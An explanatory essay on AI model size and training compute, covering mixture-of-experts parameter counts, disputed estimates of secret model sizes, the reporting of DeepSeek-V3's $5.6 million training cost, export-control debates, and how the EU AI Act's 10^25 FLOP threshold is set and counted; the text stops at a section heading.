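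DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, or 5.5 percent, are active for each token. Most of its layers contain one expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which a router picks 8 for each token. The active parameters also include other parts that every token passes through, such as attention.

Only the active count belongs in 6ND, because the training software has nothing to calculate for an expert that does not process a token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

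6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who used the total by mistake would get:

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The second answer is 18 times too high. The mistake would also have legal consequences, because it puts the model at six times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when the correct figure is a third of the threshold.

A model's total parameter count can be a poor guide to its training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 has two thirds more parameters but took less than a tenth of the compute. In DeepSeek's own comparison, the two models score within a tenth of a percentage point of each other on MMLU.

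A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total and active parameter counts, each useful for a different purpose. The active count cannot replace the total because it leaves out knowledge stored in experts that one token doesn't use but another may need.

### Why the best models shrank and then grew

The parameter counts of the most capable models fell after GPT-4. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest models would have had nearly 10 trillion by then.

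OpenAI and Anthropic had not published these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also generated 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil modelled how fast and cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4. A version one-eighth the size of GPT-4 best matched GPT-4o's speed and price, after allowing for OpenAI's profit margin.

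Erdil warned that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The error might be larger, because the method assumes that GPT-4o is a smaller copy of GPT-4. Speed depends heavily on active parameters, so if OpenAI made GPT-4o sparser, its total could be much higher. Models with published sizes give firmer evidence of the trend. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both outscored the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

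Erdil attributed the change partly to developers adopting DeepMind's advice to use more text and fewer parameters, and partly to heavy demand after ChatGPT, which gave them reason to go even further than DeepMind's rule. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both had versions with 70 billion parameters, for example, but the Llama 3 version took more than seven times as much compute to train because it used about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

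Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Speed mattered more for reasoning models, which might write ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees. Developers could also use extra compute to generate better training text instead of training a larger model.

Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last, because developers could adopt DeepMind's advice only once and better chips would make larger models affordable. He gave about an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody can check that forecast for models whose sizes remain secret, but published counts have grown. By June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev. Its total count was 2.4 times that of DeepSeek-V3,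 but its active count was only 1.3 times as large.

The blog also lists GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 753 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active. The model scored within four points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on an index of benchmarks. The blogger assumed that GPT-5.5 was up to twice as large and concluded that intelligence had "plateaued". This doesn't follow, because GPT-5.5's size was a guess and a smaller model that catches up with a larger one may have had better training.

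Companies and reporters have meanwhile returned to announcing sizes. The Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, in *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (October 2026), gave Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and called it the largest Chinese model and the largest open model. The headline described the unreleased GLM-5.5 as the largest and strongest Chinese model. The evidence for its size was leaked notes that put it between 2.5 and 3.5 trillion parameters, and 快科技 cautioned that the information was unconfirmed.

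Two months earlier, 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, another article in the Chinese technology press, had put Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters, which would make it larger than Kimi K3. It also repeated a rumour that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 had 10 trillion parameters and said this figure represented a whole new era. It estimated 8 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which it wrongly attributed to OpenAI.

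Elon Musk has been the most open about pursuing size. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), he told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the models underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said that two of the seven models then in training had 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Grok 5 was planned for the first quarter of 2026 but was still unreleased in early December. Musk had conceded that November that the latest available Grok was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

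### The 9.7-trillion estimate for GPT-5.5

OpenAI announced GPT‑5.5 on 23 April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*). Four days later, Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, published a paper estimating that the model had about 9.7 trillion parameters. He based the estimate on the model's answers to questions about obscure facts and had no inside information.

The idea behind the method is sound, because a model that knows more obscure facts probably has more parameters. A model can work out a sum, but it has to store a fact such as the year a small museum opened, and storage takes parameters. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments in which models stored roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

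Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many asked for the founding year of an institution or the speciality of a little-known computer scientist. He set the levels with six reference models of increasing strength, so that a question belonged to level 4, for example, if the fourth model could answer it and the third could not. He then tested 89 models of known size and fitted a straight line:

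score = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

Li estimated a model's undisclosed size by measuring its score and solving the equation for the number of parameters. Because the scale is logarithmic, one extra percentage point in the score raises the estimate by 17 percent. The largest model of known size had 1.6 trillion parameters, so Li also had to assume that the line continued to six times that size.

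The figure spread on Twitter and then in the Chinese technology press. A republished summary of Machine Heart's *API‑Only Probes Reveal GPT, Claude, Gemini Parameter Counts* rounded it to about 9 trillion parameters. It kept the margin of error, roughly a factor of three either way, but named the wrong university in the story of how Li got the idea. It also reported readers' doubts. Some thought such a model would be too large for OpenAI's infrastructure, and others pointed out that developers can teach a model obscure facts with artificial training text.

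Two researchers who gave their names as Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two serious problems. The first was in the scoring, which deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a difficult level. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code set them to zero. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more often. With the negative scores kept, the average for models under 1 billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

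That made the line almost twice as steep. A tenfold increase in parameters now corresponded to a rise of about 28 percentage points instead of 15, so GPT-5.5's high score implied far fewer parameters.

The second problem was flawed questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom shared a name with someone else in the field. One question asked which country contains Cape Simpson and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence thought the drop showed how unreliable the estimates were, and did not offer the new figure as the model's real size.

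Li largely agreed. In a reply published with *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, he wrote that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without any review. He listed results for different penalties and scoring rules, which put GPT-5.5 at 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and wrote that given this spread, "no single point estimate is honest."

He had chosen the settings that best fitted the models of known size, but Benjamin and Lawrence had found a milder penalty that fitted those models slightly better and gave much lower estimates for the models whose sizes were secret. A good fit below 1.6 trillion parameters therefore couldn't show which settings were right above that size.

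Li's revised paper removes the penalty and 89 flawed questions. It estimates GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which includes both the original 9.7 trillion and the critics' 1.5 trillion. Li warns that the uncertainty is even greater for models above 1 trillion. Without extended reasoning, the test puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li doesn't believe the models shrank that much. The later ones more often decline to answer when unsure, and the test counts that as not knowing.

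The two methods disagree about GPT-4o, which gives a further sense of their error. Li's original estimate was 720 billion parameters, 3.6 times Erdil's. The number of facts a model knows should reflect its total parameter count, while its speed should mostly reflect its active count. Part of the gap could therefore exist because GPT-4o is very sparse, but ordinary error in either method could also explain part of it.

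### What the count still predicts

The total number of parameters is useful to anyone who has to run a model, because it determines how much memory the model needs. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which is more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Each token uses only 37 billion of the parameters, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may need different experts. At the same precision, Kimi K3 would fill 35 such chips, with no room left for users' text.

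The active parameter count is a better guide to how much computation a model needs. At two operations per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations to generate a token, while a dense model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion. DeepSeek-V3 can therefore be cheaper to run despite being almost ten times as large, if it has enough users to keep its chips busy. Running costs also limit how large a model is worth building. Erdil estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters, in a design like GPT-4's, would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens, 50 times the price of GPT-4. He thought this was getting close to the cost of hiring a person to do the task.

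The parameter count also predicts how many facts a model can recall. In Li's revised test, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to a model's score, and Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed the general pattern in their own checks. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, while the active count explained 41 percent. The critics thought this gap was partly an artefact of the narrow range of active counts, but agreed that the total was the better predictor.

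Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones knew no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that depend more on reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about 2 percentage points a month. A buyer in 2026 could therefore use parameter counts to compare how much two models had memorised, but they were a much weaker guide to how well the models reasoned. For many tasks, a small model with a search engine can look up facts it has not memorised.

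Storing more facts also doesn't make a model better at recognising which questions it can't answer correctly. According to figures that arrowtsx.dev took from the AA-Omniscience benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 94 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. For GLM-5.2, which has less than half as many parameters, the figure was 28 percent. Li found large differences of this kind between developers, and even between one developer's successive models, which suggests that the differences depend more on training than on size.

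## DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost

Most people who heard about DeepSeek-V3 in January 2025 heard that it had cost $5.6 million to train. Reporters compared this with the billions that American companies were spending on AI, and on 27 January Nvidia lost more market value than any company had ever lost in a day. DeepSeek had calculated the figure correctly, but it covered only the rental value of the GPUs for one training run, while the American companies' spending covered much more.

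### How DeepSeek arrived at the figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes a table of costs, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
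| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The cluster had 2,048 chips and processed a trillion tokens every 3.7 days, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 55 days. The number of chip-hours is more certain than the cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard scaling formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's count, but it predicted a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper chips.

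DeepSeek wrote that the $5.6 million left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it matters.) The figure also leaves out salaries, because it is based on chip-hours. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by having it learn from a model in the company's R1 series, and the $10,000 listed under post-training could not have covered training that model. The caveat about research comes just after the total, but the abstract gives the hours for "full training" without any caveat.

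Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had hidden part of the cost, as some people suspected. It calculated that the chips had run at about 23 percent of their peak speed, which is already low for a large training run and would have been even lower if DeepSeek had used more chip-hours than it reported. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, also accepted the figure in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, though he noted that outsiders could check the model's size but not how many tokens DeepSeek had used.

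Within about a year, people were losing track of where the number came from. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes an AI fact-checker that examined a sentence about V3's training. It correctly found that the sentence overstated the chip-hours a thousandfold, but it wrongly called the $5.6 million "a community-derived estimate" that was not in DeepSeek's paper. Human reviewers marked its judgement as right.

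### From a technical report to the stock market

The $5.6 million figure had been public for almost a month when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's app soon became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store.

On the morning of 27 January, Goldman and Egan reported in CNN's *A shocking Chinese AI advancement called DeepSeek is sending US stocks plunging* that DeepSeek had spent $5.6 million "training its newest AI model", which would have been R1. By the evening they had corrected the article to say that the money was for the base model's computing power. They still compared the figure with the "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" that American companies spend on "their AI technologies", and still mentioned Meta's plan to spend more than $65 billion on AI that year. Meta's sum is over 11,000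 times DeepSeek's, but it was a large company's AI budget for a whole year.

*DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune, called the $5.6 million "peanuts" next to the billions that American technology giants had put into AI. The Washington Examiner's *Chinese AI company DeepSeek has US spooked as powerful new competitor* (2025) compared the model's cost of about $6 million with the billions OpenAI had spent on ChatGPT in 2024.

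Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent that day, cutting its market value by $588.8 billion. The previous record for a one-day loss, set by Meta, was $240 billion. Shares in electricity companies that investors had expected to supply data centres fell even further, with Constellation down 21 percent and Vistra down 28 percent. These falls are consistent with investors expecting AI to need fewer chips and less power. But the cost figure had been published a month earlier, so it can't explain the fall alone. R1's scores and the app's popularity were new, and one strategist told CNN that markets may have been looking for an excuse to pull back.

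That day President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. The Hill quoted him saying that "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less". According to The Daily Wire, he also said that "nobody really knows" if the low cost was true, but The Hill's story did not include this qualification.

India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used the figure to defend a $1.25 billion national AI programme against people who questioned its size. "$5.5 million and a very very powerful model," he said, according to NDTV's *Union Minister Praises China's DeepSeek AI, Makes An India Comparison*. In February, the Indian government's policy institute, NITI Aayog (2025), wrote of "a mere $5.6 million" but cautioned that the claim might not hold.

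### Four different costs

A final training run is one item in an AI company's annual spending. The company also pays researchers and funds their experiments, including those that fail. It buys or rents chips, which it also uses for many other jobs, and it pays to run the finished models for users.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated some of these amounts in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20, and shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created the company.

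| Quantity | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run, DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Final training run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A few tens of millions of dollars | Amodei |
| Operating DeepSeek's clusters for research and other work | $944 million | Patel and colleagues |
| 50,000 Hopper chips | About $1 billion | Amodei |
| All DeepSeek's servers | About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |
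| Meta's planned AI spending in 2025 | More than $65 billion | Goldman and Egan |

The cost of the research programme is the hardest of these to estimate. Part of the $944 million went on research, but the same chips also served DeepSeek's users and ran High-Flyer's trading models. The two hardware estimates are not independent, because Amodei took his chip count from reporting he credited to SemiAnalysis.

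DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4 percent of the 50,000 it reportedly had. At Amodei's price, buying them would have cost about $41 million, seven times what DeepSeek counted for using them. DeepSeek could use the chips again after V3 was finished, so the purchase price covers more than this one training run.

Several critics of the headline also made mistakes. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s (Fortune, 2025). Amodei said the same in interviews but later corrected himself, because the reports had described a mix of Hopper chips, not only H100s. A large stock of chips would not disprove DeepSeek's reported cost for a training run that used 2,048 of them.

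Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline wrong and compared it to quoting one part on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. Other writers then made the opposite mistake and quoted the cost of the whole as the cost of one part. The Deccan Herald said training DeepSeek had cost $1.3 billion, not $6 million, but the larger figure was an estimate of the company's spending on servers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more careful, calling the claim that DeepSeek had developed its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because the company seemed to have reported only the final round of training (Bloomberg, quoted by Tsai, 2025).

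### Opposite lessons about export controls

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Engineers who can always get more chips have little reason to use them efficiently, but DeepSeek's had to. On this view, the low cost resulted from the restrictions, and the United States would do better to invest at home than to hold back its rivals. The argument depended on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

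Amodei accepted the same number and wanted tighter controls. He argued that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the same or more and get a better model, so an efficient method is worth most to whoever has the most chips. He expected AI that surpasses people at almost everything to need millions of chips, and he thought smugglers might supply tens of thousands but not millions. Both sides had connections to the industry. Brookings disclosed donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

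In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim responded to arguments, like the one from Brookings, that a shortage of computing power led to better ideas. If it did, they wrote, start-ups with few chips should be leading the field. They also pointed out that DeepSeek had access to 10,000 A100 chips from before the export controls and had trained V3 on H800s, which the first version of the controls allowed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had himself named the chip embargo as the company's main constraint.

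People who wanted tighter rules disagreed about whether the existing ones had failed. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that "DeepSeek is an export control failure." Amodei disagreed, because officials had been closing the loopholes one by one. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls and promised a strong response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025).

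The leaders of the House China Select Committee (2025) asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, saying that DeepSeek's model had made "extensive use" of it. DeepSeek reported training both V3 and R1 on H800s. DeepSeek may well have run the finished models on H20s, which were better suited to that work.

The cost of one run could not settle this dispute, because it doesn't show what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's engineering gives Brookings some support. The H800's connections are slower than the H100's, and DeepSeek worked hard to reduce the time its chips spent exchanging data. But Epoch AI's calculations suggest that much of the difficulty came from spreading the model's experts over many chips, which would be a problem on H100s too. The figure is more informative about what the controls could realistically prevent. A company that needs only 2,048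 chips for a model like V3 can probably get them, and Amodei conceded that the rules were not designed to stop purchases on that scale.

### The $294,000 figure for R1

DeepSeek did not give a cost for R1 until 17 September 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's supplementary material put the cost at $294,000.

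This was the cost of turning V3 into R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a first version called R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the sum is:

(512 × 278 + 5,000) × $2 ≈ $294,700

Including V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model with A100 chips.

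Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the sum was in addition to about $6 million for the base model. Other outlets repeated January's mistake with a smaller number. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* contrasted the sum with "big tech's massive AI spending" and with Amodei's projection that a new model could cost more than $100 million. A Reuters story on CTV News described it as much lower than the figures reported for American rivals, and heise online's *Deepseek-R1* called it significantly lower than previous estimates.

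The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1's additional training was lower than the one careful estimate of that stage. In January, Epoch AI had put it at about $1 million and warned that this was as likely to be too high as too low. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek did not disclose how much computing R1 used because the amount would reveal a larger stock of chips, but the published run needed only a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. Nvidia also confirmed that it had delivered the chips before the United States restricted them, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

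### How surprising the cost was

V3's final training run cost less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but not thousands of times less. If "a few" tens of millions means between $20 million and $50 million, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost four to nine times as much. Anthropic later told Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

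Some of that gap was to be expected, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls every year. Amodei guessed that it fell about fourfold a year. In Lin and Heim's figures, the computing needed halves every eight months and hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, which together imply the same rate. By Amodei's account, V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Over that period, a fourfold yearly fall would cut the cost of a $30 million run to between $9 million and $14 million.

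V3 cost roughly half that. Amodei explained the difference by judging V3 to be about a factor of two behind the American models, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. His conclusion that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best" depends on this judgement of a competitor's product, which he based partly on Anthropic's internal tests. Epoch AI also doubted that DeepSeek had leapt ahead, and guessed that it was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

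People who knew only the published figures had more reason to be surprised. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, took more than 11 times as much training compute to reach similar scores on MMLU, and the usual trend would explain less than a factor of two over that period. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* also said DeepSeek had achieved the same performance at one-eleventh of the hardware cost, a far more reasonable ratio than those in most of that day's headlines. Amodei himself praised DeepSeek's engineering and thought it significant that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

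Investors had less reason to conclude that AI companies would need fewer chips. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used well over 30 times as much compute as V3. An American company could also train a model cheaply while spending billions overall. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, or $4.2 million at the hourly price DeepSeek assumed. It gives about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, a smaller open model. Counted this way, training runs costing a few million dollars were soon fairly ordinary.

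DeepSeek's prices were a separate matter from its training cost. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens when o1 cost $60, a gap that Epoch AI attributed mostly to OpenAI's profit margin. SemiAnalysis later found that DeepSeek also saved money by processing more requests together on each chip, which lowered the cost per token but made users wait longer, and by setting a lower maximum input length than most large providers.

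DeepSeek's models were still cheap to use in late 2026. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a biology project whose AI agents used 75.1 billion tokens on DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the smaller V4.1 Flash, which cost about $3,300 at list prices. About 98 percent of the tokens were text that DeepSeek's servers had already processed and stored, so the average price per token would be much higher for a customer who sent new text each time.

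## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of the most advanced in the world, and it places extra duties on developers who offer such a model in Europe. DeepSeek's V3 would have crossed this threshold with slightly more than three times as much training compute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office.

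### From a number to a legal duty

The Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The provider (the company that offers the model under its own name) must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists further duties for providers of models "with systemic risk". They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce any risks it poses across the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the general duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

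The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to enter this class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The second way is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

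Because the definition moves with the technology, the fixed number becomes outdated unless somebody changes it. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 would have used about a tenth as much compute as the leaders, yet the law would still presume that it was one of them.

A provider can contest the presumption. Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and can submit evidence with the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof on the provider, which should supply test scores, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The provider can't argue that its safeguards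 make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists these as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so it could qualify mainly because many businesses use it.

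The Commission can also change the figure of 10^25 without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, or add other indicators, when advances in algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but doesn't specify whether the figure should go up or down. Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, any threshold should be a "strong" predictor of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

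### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament wanted to impose duties on the developers of all such models, with no compute threshold. In the autumn of 2023, negotiators moved towards two tiers, with heavier duties only for the most capable models.

That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for the models themselves and asked for codes of conduct instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were start-ups that hoped to compete with the American companies. But the paper was about whether to regulate models at all, so it isn't evidence that the three governments wanted a higher number. The compromise text in the final talks in early December set the threshold at 10^25 operations, and negotiators reached a political agreement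 on 8 December. Six weeks earlier, the United States had chosen a figure ten times as high for its reporting rule.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act initially set the threshold at 10^25 operations "to capture the most advanced models". In December 2023, the Commission had identified these models as OpenAI's GPT-4 and, probably, Google DeepMind's Gemini.

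For that purpose, 10^25 was the obvious choice among round powers of ten. A threshold of 10^24 would also have covered Google's older PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens (2.5 × 10^24 FLOP), and Falcon 180B, an open model from Abu Dhabi (3.8 × 10^24). A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no models. Even 10^25 had a borderline case in Inflection-2, which the American start-up Inflection AI announced two weeks before the agreement and said it had trained with about 10^25 FLOP.

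The negotiators also meant the threshold to be just low enough to catch GPT-4, but OpenAI had never published that model's training compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, uncertain by a factor of 31 in either direction. The true figure could therefore be well below the threshold, though the more detailed reports about GPT-4's training suggest otherwise.

Neither the Act's preamble nor the Commission's explanations contain a calculation connecting 10^25 operations to a particular danger. They also don't record who proposed that figure or whether anyone argued for 10^24 or 10^26. The evidence suggests only that negotiators wanted a number that separated one or two leading models from the rest, as 10^25 did in December 2023.

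### A lower line at 10^23

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no test that a small company could apply to its own model. The preamble mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality but gives no amount of training data. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission decided that it could not list all the relevant abilities. It chose training compute instead because compute combines parameters and data in a single figure, though it called compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

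Under the guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training GPT-3 took about three times that much. The law firm Freshfields noted that the draft guidelines had set the figure at 10^22. The Commission explained that it had based the draft partly on models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, and that it no longer considered those models representative.

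To justify 10^23, the Commission calculated the training compute of eight unnamed models, most with between 600 million and 4 billion parameters. The largest, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, which is below the threshold. The smallest has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations and puts it above the threshold. A rule based on parameters alone would rank these two models in the opposite order.

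The lower figure of 10^23 FLOP is easier to set aside than 10^25. A system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and a model below 10^23 can still qualify as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

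### Which operations count

Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, points out. The EU counts more. Its threshold applies to the cumulative compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which the guidelines divide roughly as follows:

| Developers must count | Developers need not count |
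|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training that changes the parameters | Testing the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples they throw away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training earlier models whose parameters they merge or reuse | Training a larger model that teaches the new one by distillation |
| | Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something |
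| | Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning |

If a developer generates 100 answers with a model and keeps the best 10 as private training data, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. But it can leave out the compute used to train the model that generated them. A small model can therefore learn from one trained with 10^26 FLOP and stay below 10^25 itself.

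Under the AI Act, every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Under the American export rules, an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training may finish in half the time, but its total under the Act stays the same.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, supported using compute as a first filter but objected to counting any compute used after pretraining. They argued that the scaling laws relate performance only to pretraining compute, and that repeating the calculation after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. They also thought counting later compute would rarely matter, since fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of.

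The second of these arguments is weaker now. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. If a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on each, the model falls below the threshold when only pretraining is counted, but the EU's count is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. Heim and Koessler's first argument still applies, because nobody has shown that an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds as much capability, or risk, as one spent on pretraining.

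Developers have to make their first estimate of a model's training compute before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep counting, because the Commission treats all later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, and a model can exceed the threshold months after its release.

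The Commission accepts either of the two usual methods, counting operations or working from the hardware, and requires the estimate to be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported value. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith could therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. An honest report guarantees that the true amount is below the threshold only if the reported figure is about 7.7 × 10^24 or less.

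### Llama 3.1 405B under the rules

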